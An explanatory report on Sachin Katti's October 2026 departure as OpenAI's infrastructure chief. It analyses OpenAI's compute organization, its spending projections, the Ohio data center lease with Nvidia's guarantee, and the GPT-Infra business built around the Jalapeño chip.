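# Sachin Katti's departure as OpenAI's infrastructure chief, October 2026

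## What OpenAI's compute organization does and what it plans to spend

Sachin Katti, a former Intel executive, ran infrastructure at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from late November 2025 until October 2026. He announced his departure on October 14 and planned to stay on as an adviser (Kumar, 2026, *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”*). Uday Ruddarraju, who previously ran infrastructure at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, took over the compute and data center units (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive*).

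Compute means the computing power a company uses to train AI models and run them for users. An ordinary software company hardly needs an executive to manage it, because it can rent servers from Amazon or Microsoft and add more within a week if it underestimates its needs. OpenAI can't do that, because much of the capacity it wants hasn't been built yet. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar says that AI infrastructure needs planning years ahead, while models, products and demand change much faster.

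OpenAI also owns very little of this infrastructure. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, put its debt at zero and its capital spending at just $46 million a quarter. So the compute organization, which plans, obtains and runs OpenAI's computing power, spends much of its effort getting other companies to build infrastructure and making what they build work together.

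OpenAI's compute organization had three main teams under Katti in March 2026, according to Deep News' *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*. Chris Malone and Adrian Caulfield led the engineers who designed the server clusters, including their size and location. Peter Hoeschele's team handled contracts with cloud and chip companies. Nick Saddock's team tracked the sites that other firms were building for OpenAI and pressed builders and network crews to bring servers online quickly. Richard Ho led the group designing OpenAI's own chips, which was outside the compute organization. He and Katti both reported to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

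Much of this work goes under the name Stargate, whose meaning has changed. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published that January, Stargate was a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX supplied the first equity, with SoftBank responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. By September, OpenAI (2025) was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes it as a catchall brand for all of the company's data center plans. The goal OpenAI met early was to sign contracts for 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in the United States by 2029. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and the size of an AI data center is usually measured in gigawatts. That same month,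 *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by the AI research group Epoch AI, found about 0.6 GW running across the seven US sites.

### From a forecast to working servers

The work starts with a guess about demand, which Friar says OpenAI bases on growth in users and workloads, commitments from business customers, use of its programming interface, how busy its existing machines are, revenue, and progress in its models. OpenAI's engineers, with help from one of its own models, cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent, so the same work needs fewer servers. But the day before Friar's essay appeared, OpenAI had also cut the price of one model by 80 percent, and lower prices attract more work. Planners have to estimate the combined effect for a future year whose models and prices aren't yet known.

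Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, explains that training a new model, answering millions of short questions and running agents around the clock place different demands on chips, networks and power. OpenAI therefore uses a range of chips. Most are still Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, but OpenAI also uses chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, along with Jalapeño, its own design, made with Broadcom for running finished models. Its choice also depends on which chips are available. 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, a Chinese-language report from September 2026, cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that supply could meet only about 70 percent of demand.

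The next step is finding a site, which mostly means finding electricity. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the requirements as power, land, permits, transmission lines, workers, local support and partners who are ready to start. Grid connections can take so long that at least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn natural gas on the premises, according to Epoch AI, which expects this to save time but raise costs. Local support isn't guaranteed either. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the seven sites, has banned future data centers.

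Finance has to be in place before much building happens, and the difference between building, leasing and renting matters at this stage, as explained below. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The one-year figure relies on xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site.

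After a data center building is finished, crews still have to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect them into one network before it can provide compute. Epoch AI allows 150 days in its construction timelines between a completed roof and first operation, or longer if cooling or power is late. Large sites go through these stages one building at a time. At Abilene, Texas, the most advanced Stargate site, probably only four of the eight buildings were working in April 2026.

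The last task, dividing the capacity, continues for as long as the servers run. A GPU that is training a model isn't available to answer users' questions. OpenAI (2026), announcing a $122 billion funding round in March, wrote that its training fleet and most of its service to users run on Nvidia GPUs, so research and products presumably compete for many of the same machines. Friar's general rule is to use premium systems where capability matters most and cheaper ones where scale and cost matter more. The rule doesn't specify how much research should wait when ChatGPT is busy.

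### Building, leasing and renting

Building means that OpenAI develops a site itself. It raises the money, owns the result, and bears the cost of overruns and delays. It also has to wait for land and permits, and then for construction. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that price, the $46 million that OpenAI spent on capital goods in one quarter would buy roughly one megawatt, so OpenAI had not built much itself, at least until mid-2026.

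Leasing means renting a whole finished facility from a developer. In January 2026 OpenAI signed a lease for a 1.2 GW data center in Milam County, Texas, which SB Energy, a SoftBank company, builds and operates (OpenAI, 2026). In a standard lease, the landlord pays for construction and the tenant starts paying when it gets the building, so during a delay the landlord loses rent and the tenant goes without compute. Here, OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy, so OpenAI helped finance its landlord and shares the landlord's risk if construction is late. *Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), puts SB Energy's AI-lab commitments at 2,057 times its yearly revenue. If that is even roughly right, SB Energy depends almost entirely on those commitments. Lenders to such a company may want a guarantee, a promise by a third party such as Nvidia to make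 payments if the tenant does not.

Leasing a data center does not make it faster to build. Construction at the Milam County site began in the third quarter of 2025, and in April 2026 Epoch AI projected completion for the end of 2028, with a first building due much sooner.

When OpenAI rents compute, it pays a cloud company to use its servers, and the cloud company raises the money for them, usually by borrowing. Oracle expected to spend about $70 billion on capital projects in its 2027 fiscal year, as 鲍 and 张 report, and planned to raise about $40 billion through debt and new shares. CoreWeave, a smaller specialist in AI servers, spent $5.7 billion more cash than it brought in during a single quarter. OpenAI's payments begin as capacity arrives, so a late data center delays both the compute and the payments for it.

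Renting is by far the quickest way to get computing capacity if the servers already exist. Otherwise, the customer has to wait for construction. Most of the 6 GW in OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, for example, was still in development in September 2026. Big rental contracts typically commit the customer for five to eight years.

One site can also combine several of these arrangements. At Abilene, a company called Crusoe built the buildings, Oracle owns the hardware, and OpenAI uses the machines through Oracle's cloud. OpenAI calls Abilene "our flagship Stargate site", but by the definitions used here, OpenAI is renting.

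### What one gigawatt means

A 1 GW site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs per building at Abilene, so the eight buildings should hold 400,000, on a planned 1.2 GW. That is about 330,000 GPUs per gigawatt, or 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of cooling and other site power. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, needs more power per chip. Foxconn, which assembles such servers, estimates up to 3,557 racks per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is up to about 256,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

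For the electricity, a cost model by Epoch AI supplies the inputs. It assumes 1 GW of computing equipment, 14 percent more power on top for cooling and other overheads, and an average load of 71 percent. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,090 gigawatt-hours

At the price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's model, that costs about $590 million a year, compared with Foxconn's figure of $1.3 billion. Utilization alone can't explain the gap, because even running the site at full capacity all year would cost only about $830 million at that price. Foxconn must be assuming more expensive power, larger overheads, or both.

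Either way, electricity is a small part of the cost. Of the $44 billion in capital cost that Epoch AI estimates per gigawatt, $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. Foxconn's estimate for Vera Rubin is up to $47 billion, and OpenAI's executives were using about $50 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. These figures are close, so $45 to $50 billion seems a fair working number. If the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, though, it powers fewer servers and the cost falls to about $30 billion.

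In Epoch AI's model, 1 GW costs $8.5 billion a year when spread over the life of the equipment, and electricity is about 7 percent of that. The total depends more on how long the chips stay useful. It rises to $13 billion a year if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Because most of the cost is hardware, a finished gigawatt that sits idle for lack of networking still costs its owner more than $600 million a month, which is a decent argument for making one person responsible for the whole chain.

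### The spending figures

The press has reported a series of very large figures for OpenAI's spending plans. Most of them cover different things and are not revisions of one another, though they can look that way.

The largest figure is the $1.4 trillion in commitments, over about eight years, that OpenAI was citing in late 2025. Fortune (2025) ties it to roughly 30 GW of capacity. That works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly the cost of building and equipping a data center from scratch, so the $1.4 trillion looks like the cost of the whole build-out, whoever pays for it. The investor Tunguz added up the contracts supplier by supplier and got $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035.

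In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. It presented this as a moderation of its earlier figure, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI may have moderated its plans somewhat, but the $800 billion difference between the two figures can't be read as a cut, because the new figure covers a period ending about three years earlier and describes a spending target rather than commitments.

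In March, Deep News reported a figure of "up to" $665 billion for cloud servers by 2030. This number is larger even though it covers a narrower category, probably because it is a ceiling.

By July the projection had risen to about $750 billion through 2030. Quartz credits the figure to The Wall Street Journal, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud companies. This does look like a revision of the $600 billion figure, since both run through 2030 and cover much the same spending. OODA Loop adds that the spending had caused tension between Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Friar.

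In September, the Financial Times reported a still higher figure from a company presentation prepared in July for a computing deal, which put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion by the end of 2030. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* relays the presentation's other totals, cumulative revenue of $840 billion and a cash shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI was thus planning to spend slightly more on compute than it expected to receive in revenue. Stan warns that "infrastructure" may include items that the February figure left out, so part of the 43 percent rise may reflect a different definition. The same may be true of the $106 billion difference between the two July figures.

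CNBC still used $600 billion when it reported on Katti's departure in October, probably because OpenAI had given investors that figure publicly, while the higher ones came from an unnamed person and a private presentation. By the time Katti left, $600 billion was out of date, and $750–856 billion is the better range for what OpenAI expected to spend.

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and estimated that it would spend $614 billion by 2030, as 杨 (2026) reported in November in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The largest are contracts of about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, some of which run past 2030. The total is close to OpenAI's old $600 billion figure, apparently by coincidence, since Moerdler was counting known contracts and OpenAI was forecasting its needs. Moerdler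 assumes that every contract goes to plan, in which case annual spending would peak at $184 billion in 2031, a year that the "by 2030" figures exclude. He notes that construction delays or cancellations would reduce or defer the spending.

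## What was announced on October 14, 2026

On Wednesday, October 14, Katti, the executive responsible for turning those contracts into working servers, gave a month's notice. He announced his departure on LinkedIn, an OpenAI spokesperson said Ruddarraju would succeed him, and Ruddarraju spoke to Bloomberg. Almost everything on the record about the change comes from these three statements.

### Katti's career before OpenAI

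Katti started out in radio engineering. He graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received a doctorate from MIT in 2009 and became a professor at Stanford. His lab worked on full-duplex radios, which send and receive on the same frequency at the same time. Ordinary radios can't do this because their own signal drowns out the much weaker incoming one. Katti co-founded Kumu Networks to sell the technology, and later co-founded and ran Uhana, which used AI to monitor and tune mobile networks and is now part of the software company VMware, according to Kumar.

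He joined Intel in 2021. Bloomberg Law's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) reports that he likes to say he'd never had a real job before then, though he had already founded two companies. CRN's *Intel AI Leader Sachin Katti Decamps To OpenAI* reports that he led Intel's networking and edge computing group (edge computing means processing data close to where it is produced) from early 2023 and became chief technology and AI officer in April 2025. He held that post for about seven months. When Intel confirmed his exit on November 10, 2025, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, took over the role, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025).

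OpenAI seems to have hired Katti mainly as an engineer. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote at the time that Katti would work "on designing and building our compute infrastructure". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Taps Intel’s Sachin Katti to Build Compute Backbone for AGI* likewise described the job as heading the compute infrastructure division. By the time he left, the job also involved a lot of dealmaking. He had taken charge of Stargate in March. 东方财富网's *OpenAI算力业务负责人据悉将离职* (2026) says he controlled the pace of the program and signed further agreements with suppliers such as Amazon's cloud business.

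Another Chinese report, IT之家's *入职约1年：OpenAI基础设施与AI算力负责人卡蒂离职* (2026), also credits Katti with securing compute from SoftBank and Oracle. Both companies were Stargate partners ten months before he arrived, so he may have extended those relationships, but he didn't start them.

### Katti's post

Katti, who had joined OpenAI in late November 2025, wrote that "after an incredible year at OpenAI" he had "decided to move on to build something new". He said his last day would be November 15 and that he would advise the company after that.

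Reports differ on where Katti posted the announcement. IT之家 says he posted it on X, and attributes the adviser role to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Kumar and 财经网's *OpenAI基础设施与算力负责人辞职* (2026) both say he posted it on LinkedIn and included the adviser role in the post. He may well have used both sites, since he had announced his move from Intel on X. Katti announced the adviser role himself, so it doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

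The post lists the year's achievements as new computing capacity and the launch of GPT-Infra, an OpenAI business that applies its models to infrastructure work. Katti then says the job taught him about chips, the systems built from them, data centers, energy, supply chains, financing, and the economics of AI.

That list covers most of the work of a compute organization. Katti probably already knew the first items well from Intel, which designs chips and sells them to companies that build servers. Radio labs and chipmakers offer less practice in financing. Because other companies borrow to build OpenAI's data centers, someone in Katti's position would have seen how landlords, cloud companies and lenders divide the risk.

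He ends by writing that AI "is reshaping the entire computing stack", meaning all the hardware and software from the chip to the finished product. He thinks this change has only just begun, and he wants to combine what he has learned in whatever he builds next. He says he has "total confidence in Uday and the team".

The warm tone is weak evidence of whether Katti chose to leave, because farewell posts are nearly always warm and executives write that they have "decided to move on" whether or not someone pushed them out. The last day and the adviser role are more reliable, because OpenAI would have had good reason to correct them if they were wrong.

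### What OpenAI and Ruddarraju said

OpenAI's spokesperson said that Ruddarraju, already chief technology officer (CTO) of compute, would replace Katti and lead the overall compute organization. In the statement as Kumar and 财经网 report it, the spokesperson said nothing else and gave no reason for Katti's departure.

According to Constantin, Ruddarraju told Bloomberg that "Sachin has done an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships". He expected a smooth handover and said he would now have to spend more time on the commercial side.

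This is the most informative of the three statements because Ruddarraju praised Katti's partnerships rather than his engineering or the pace of construction. It's only one compliment, but it fits how the work was already divided. OpenAI's data center chief, Chris Malone, had left in August, and TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that at least three people then shared his duties. Ruddarraju led the data center team, Brent Mayo ran the program for building and delivering sites, and Spas Lazarov led data center engineering. By October, Ruddarraju already had much of the technical work, so the main thing left to take over from Katti was probably the relationships with suppliers.

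Brockman doesn't seem to have commented on Katti's exit. IT之家 ends its report with his remark that OpenAI's prominence brings extra scrutiny to every departure, but he said this earlier, about departures in general.

### Who took over which duties

Constantin describes the change as putting compute and infrastructure under one executive. That is mostly right, but GPT-Infra, which Katti had run since July, moved to Richard Ho, OpenAI's chip chief. The business leaders who worked under Katti kept their jobs.

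| Duty | Before the announcement | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The compute organization as a whole | Katti | Ruddarraju |
| Commercial partnerships | Business leaders under Katti | The same leaders, presumably under Ruddarraju |
| Data center team | Ruddarraju | Ruddarraju |
| Building and delivering sites | Brent Mayo | No change announced |
| Data center engineering | Spas Lazarov | No change announced |
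| GPT-Infra | Katti | Richard Ho |

Ho is a natural choice for GPT-Infra, since designing chips is one of its main uses. But in March his group was outside the compute organization. If it still is, GPT-Infra has left the compute organization too, and Ruddarraju's job is slightly narrower than Katti's was. That may suit Ruddarraju, because GPT-Infra has its own customers and he already has to learn the commercial side of obtaining compute.

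Keeping the business leaders probably matters more in the short run. An executive in Katti's position sets terms and settles the hardest disputes, but other people usually handle the weekly calls about delivery dates and invoices. If that was true at OpenAI, most suppliers will keep dealing with the people they already know.

It isn't clear what will happen to Ruddarraju's old post, CTO of compute, which he had held only since July. OpenAI may have him do both that job and Katti's, or appoint someone else to the old post. If he keeps both, he will check whether designs will work and also negotiate to pay for them. That could speed up decisions, but it would also give him a great deal to do.

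### What Katti plans to build

Neither Katti nor OpenAI appears to have said anything more publicly by early December 2026, almost three weeks after his last day. The only reason given for his departure is therefore the one in the post, that he wants to build something new.

Katti hasn't said what his next project is. His post doesn't say that it will be a company, though that seems most likely given his history. He has co-founded two companies, and one of them, Kumu, grew directly out of the research he was doing at the time. A company that grew out of his work at OpenAI would follow the same pattern.

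It is harder to guess what such a company would do. A chip designer, a data center developer, an energy supplier and a firm that arranges financing would each fit something on Katti's list. He wrote that he wants to bring all his experience together, so the business may combine several of these, but I wouldn't infer much from one sentence in a farewell post.

The answer matters to OpenAI because it would determine whether Katti becomes a supplier or a competitor. Capacity is scarce, and a developer with sites and power could lease it to OpenAI or just as easily to another AI company.

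### What an adviser role can be for

Katti and OpenAI haven't disclosed how long he will advise the company, how much time he will give it or what he will receive in return. The background below covers such roles in general, and some of it may not apply to him.

The most common purpose of an advisory role is to help with the handover. A contract records what two companies agreed, but it often leaves out why they agreed to it, which concessions were the hardest and what somebody promised over the phone. A successor who can call the person who negotiated it saves a lot of time. Successors need this help most in the first few months, so an adviser who serves only for a handover usually doesn't stay long.

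Advisers can also help reassure partners. OpenAI's large rental contracts last for years, and Katti was there for only one year. A supplier that has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI may worry when its main contact leaves, and a call from that contact, still on good terms with the company, can reassure it. Ruddarraju's comments suggest that he is thinking about both the handover and the partnerships.

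An adviser role can also reduce or worsen conflicts of interest. Someone who has run compute at OpenAI probably knows what suppliers charge, which sites are late and how much capacity the company expects to need, all of which would be valuable to almost any new business in the field. California, where OpenAI is based, voids most agreements that bar people from competing with a former employer, but duties of confidentiality continue after they leave. An adviser agreement gives OpenAI more control, because the company can require the adviser to disclose outside interests and can end the arrangement if they conflict with its own.

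But under the same agreement, the adviser may also keep receiving new information. If Katti's new business sells to OpenAI, he could be advising OpenAI while owning part of one of its suppliers. Companies usually handle this by keeping the adviser out of certain discussions, which works best when they know what the new business is.

Some adviser roles involve hardly any work. A company may offer the title as a courtesy, or to let a departing executive keep earning shares for a while. The title is easy to give and makes an exit look friendly, so it is weak evidence on its own that Katti and OpenAI parted on good terms.

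## The view that Katti left after a successful year

Katti says he left after a very good year because he wants to start something new. He wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had secured "double-digit gigawatts of new compute capacity" from "Ohio, Portsmouth, Georgia, Trainium and several other projects". According to Kumar, Katti also wrote that it had taken only three months to turn GPT-Infra into "a real business" with customers and partners.

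OpenAI has said less, but its statements are consistent with this account. Ruddarraju praised Katti's work on the partnerships, and the business leaders under Katti are staying. Ruddarraju joined OpenAI in July 2025, four months before Katti. If the account is right, the departure needs no further explanation, since Katti had founded companies before, had signed the deals OpenAI needed, and left when someone else was ready to run them.

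Outsiders can check much of this because companies announce large deals and Nvidia, as a public company, has to describe its obligations in securities filings.

### The deals on Katti's list

The Ohio project is by far the biggest. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 GW at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, southern Ohio. SB Energy, the SoftBank company that is also OpenAI's landlord in Milam County, Texas, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia will supply the computing equipment.

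Those 8 GW power only the servers. The site also needs power for cooling and other equipment, and Nvidia (2026) gives the new generating capacity as 10 GW or more. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, puts the cost at $33 billion for the power plant and $4.2 billion for transmission lines. SB Energy is to pay for the lines. American officials say Japan is funding the gas-fired generation under a 2025 trade deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

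OpenAI did not disclose what the campus itself would cost. In July, Lilly put the whole project at $500 billion (*OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center*, 2026). At $45 to $50 billion per gigawatt, 8 GW would cost $360 to $400 billion, and the power plant and lines would bring the total to roughly $400 to $440 billion, so Lilly's figure is on the high side but believable.

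The payment terms look good for OpenAI, which starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available, as in a standard lease. But the lease covers only what the industry calls land, power and shell, meaning a site with electricity and a building ready for servers. The chips are a separate expense, and Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of a gigawatt. Most of the spending on the Ohio site that Katti's team secured is therefore still to come.

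"Portsmouth" is almost certainly the same project. The old uranium plant was the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, and Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* places the new campus "in Portsmouth, Ohio". Katti may have put the city and the state in the wrong order. His "Ohio" could also mean Lordstown, a separate site at the other end of the state, but Fox Business' *OpenAI announces five new Stargate data center locations in multiple states* had already listed Lordstown in September 2025, two months before Katti arrived. Whichever he meant, there is no good reason to count 8 GW twice.

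The Georgia site, Project Camellia, is the first that OpenAI designed and led itself, according to Constantin, who puts its cost at $30 billion and credits Katti with leading it. It is the closest OpenAI has come to building rather than leasing or renting. By late August 2026, Friar was writing that the project would cover its own infrastructure and energy costs and that independent auditors would check its commitments every year. It is less clear who will own the site. OpenAI's capital spending was tiny until at least the middle of the year, so outside investors may well put up most of the money.

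The price gives a rough idea of Camellia's size. If the $30 billion includes the chips, it buys about 0.7 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt. If it covers everything except the chips, it buys about 2.1 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt.

Trainium is a chip that Amazon designs, and OpenAI rents servers that use it at Amazon's own sites. This deal's capacity is the hardest to estimate. Moerdler, the Bernstein analyst, counted $138 billion in OpenAI's contracts with Amazon, which may also cover other services and chips. One gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, so $138 billion would pay for about 2 GW over eight years or 3.2 GW over five, and less after Amazon's profit. Trainium's share is probably 3 GW at most.

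### Adding up the gigawatts

Ohio, Georgia and Trainium total between 9 and 13 GW. Katti's "several other projects" may include the Milam County lease, which OpenAI signed in January 2026, less than two months after he joined. That would add 1.2 GW, although OpenAI and its partners had announced the site in September 2025 and construction had started before he arrived.

So "double-digit gigawatts" is very likely true, though possibly only just. Counting power plants instead of servers gives 10 GW from Ohio alone. Without Ohio, even the generous estimates total only about 6 GW.

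The partners Katti names make the total look bigger than it is. He thanks Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Oracle, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Cerebras and CoreWeave, but several of those relationships began before he took the job. OpenAI (2025) announced its agreement for 6 GW of AMD chips on October 6, 2025, about seven weeks before he joined. The agreement gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it buys more chips and the two companies meet other targets. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, so Katti may have helped carry out the agreement.

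The work with Broadcom on OpenAI's own chip also predates him. Samples were running in OpenAI's lab by June 2026 after a nine-month design phase, so design must have started by September 2025.

| Deal | Date | Partners | Capacity | Cost | Site owner | What OpenAI pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (PORTS-Pike) | August 17, 2026 | SB Energy, Nvidia | About 8 GW | Perhaps $400–500 billion with chips | SB Energy | Rent and power, as buildings open |
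| Georgia (Project Camellia) | By August 2026 | OpenAI leads | Perhaps 0.7–2.1 GW | $30 billion | Unclear | The project's infrastructure and energy |
| Trainium | In Katti's year, by his account | Amazon | Perhaps up to 3 GW | Part of $138 billion | Amazon | Use of servers |
| Milam County, Texas | January 2026 | SB Energy | 1.2 GW | Unclear | SB Energy | Rent |
| AMD | October 6, 2025 | AMD | 6 GW of chips | Tens of billions of dollars | None, chips only | Chips |

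Adding AMD's 6 GW to the rest would be a mistake in any case, because an agreement for chips and a lease for the building that houses them can cover the same gigawatt. Nvidia, for example, counts about 12 GW of existing and planned commitments from OpenAI through 2030, rising to about 16 GW if it supports the second half of the Ohio campus. The 12 GW evidently include the first half.

Nvidia has exclusive rights at OpenAI's Ohio campus, with limited exceptions, so AMD's chips will have to go elsewhere. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that this shuts both AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus OpenAI has planned. OpenAI therefore still needs several gigawatts of space for chips it has agreed to buy.

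### How Nvidia's guarantee works

SB Energy has to spend heavily in Ohio before OpenAI pays any rent. Its lenders have to believe that OpenAI will keep paying into the 2040s, but OpenAI loses money and has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia writes that leading AI labs are often growing faster than "their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support", so it has put its own credit behind the lease.

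Nvidia (2026) set out the main terms in its quarterly report of August 26. Nvidia pays nothing as long as OpenAI pays SB Energy. The guarantees cover leases for about 4.25 GW, which SB Energy will build in nine phases. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase to be finished in its 2029 fiscal year, roughly calendar 2028. If SB Energy never finishes a building, the guarantee for it presumably never starts, so lenders still bear the risk that construction goes wrong.

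Once a lease is running, OpenAI can trigger the guarantee in two ways, by becoming insolvent and defaulting on the lease or by failing to make the required payments, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The contract sets a guaranteed minimum value for each lease, which includes the costs of the data center, its power and its transmission lines, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. If the guarantee is triggered, SB Energy gets what it can from a new tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia generally pays the rest of that minimum rather than taking over the rent for 20 years.

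If OpenAI defaulted on one phase when its guaranteed value was $10 billion, and a replacement lease was worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. If another AI company paid the full price, Nvidia would owe nothing. Nvidia can also take over the lease, help find a new tenant or arrange a sale.

OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for whatever Nvidia pays. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) argues that this promise is close to worthless, because it comes due only when OpenAI has failed to pay its rent. That is mostly right, but OpenAI could miss a payment without going bankrupt. It might run short of cash for a few months or dispute a bill, and repay Nvidia later. Even in a bankruptcy, Nvidia could file a claim and might recover part of what it paid.

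State of AI's better argument is that OpenAI is most likely to default when the whole AI industry is in trouble, and no new tenant will then want 4.25 GW in rural Ohio. That depends on why OpenAI fails, though. If it loses its customers to a rival, the rival will need more computing power and may want the site. If demand for AI collapses generally, Nvidia could owe a great deal while its chip sales are falling.

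Nvidia's guarantees shrink over each 20-year lease, and they end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. That condition is the clearest sign that the guarantees substitute for a credit rating OpenAI doesn't have yet.

The cap on all these payments is $105 billion. It applies only to the first 4.25 GW, so it comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt, not the $13 billion or so that dividing by the whole 8 GW would give. The cap doesn't cover the price of the chips, but it is still well above the $14 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI allows for everything except computing hardware. The difference presumably reflects new power plants and transmission lines, and the cost of financing them.

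When Lilly wrote about the talks in late July, Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) links the lower final figure to worries about artificial demand for chips. State of AI relays a report that Nvidia cut the guarantee after investors objected to the risk. But if the $250 billion was for all 8 GW, about four fifths of the reduction comes from covering only half the campus, and the rest comes from guaranteeing about $25 billion per gigawatt instead of $31 billion. Nvidia has kept an option to support another 3.8 GW, which at the lower rate would bring its exposure back up to about $200 billion.

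These are large sums even for Nvidia. It earned $118 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, and all its earlier guarantees of this kind totaled $3.5 billion. In return, it gets the exclusive right to fill the site. Nvidia expects $150 to $200 billion in revenue each time the first 4.25 GW is equipped, and the buildings should outlast several generations of equipment.

Critics call this sort of arrangement circular financing, in which a supplier supports a customer who uses the support to buy from the supplier. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose investors already include OpenAI and SoftBank. Huang's answer was "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." He is right about who pays the rent, but the critics have a point. SB Energy would probably have found the campus much harder to finance without Nvidia's support, which Nvidia gave to sell chips.

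The guarantee is both a success and a concession in Katti's record. Although OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, it obtained the use of its largest campus for 20 years and owes no rent until the buildings are ready. But it gave up most of its choice of chip suppliers there, and Friar writes that having such a choice helps OpenAI keep prices down.

### GPT-Infra and the Jalapeño chip

GPT-Infra sells access to OpenAI's models for chip design and other uses. Katti mentioned customers in his post but named none. Chip companies are the most likely buyers. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut the usual development time for a chip in half and that others in the industry have already asked how.

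Chip design suits language models because much of it is programming. Engineers write specialized code that describes what a chip should do, and software turns that code into a layout of transistors and wires. The engineers then test the design repeatedly in simulation before anyone makes the chip. A model can write some of the code, suggest tests, read error reports and propose changes to make a circuit smaller or faster. Simulators can check many of its suggestions automatically, so the model can try a lot of them. Models can also help with kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations.

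OpenAI's main evidence that this works is Jalapeño, its own chip for running finished models. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip with Broadcom on June 24 and said it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI believes no company has ever developed a comparable chip faster.

The interviewer in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Richard Ho, mentions hearing 16 and 19 months as well as nine. People are probably counting from different points, since a company can spend a long time deciding what it wants before design proper begins. After tape-out, the factory still has to make the chip and engineers have to test it. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026.

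It is also hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI credits its models with accelerating "parts of the design and optimization process", but it also credits close work between its hardware and software engineers and Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon. A third company, Celestica, contributed the boards and racks. There is no version of Jalapeño designed without the models to compare it with. Broadcom has made custom chips for other companies for years, and its experience might account for much of the time saved.

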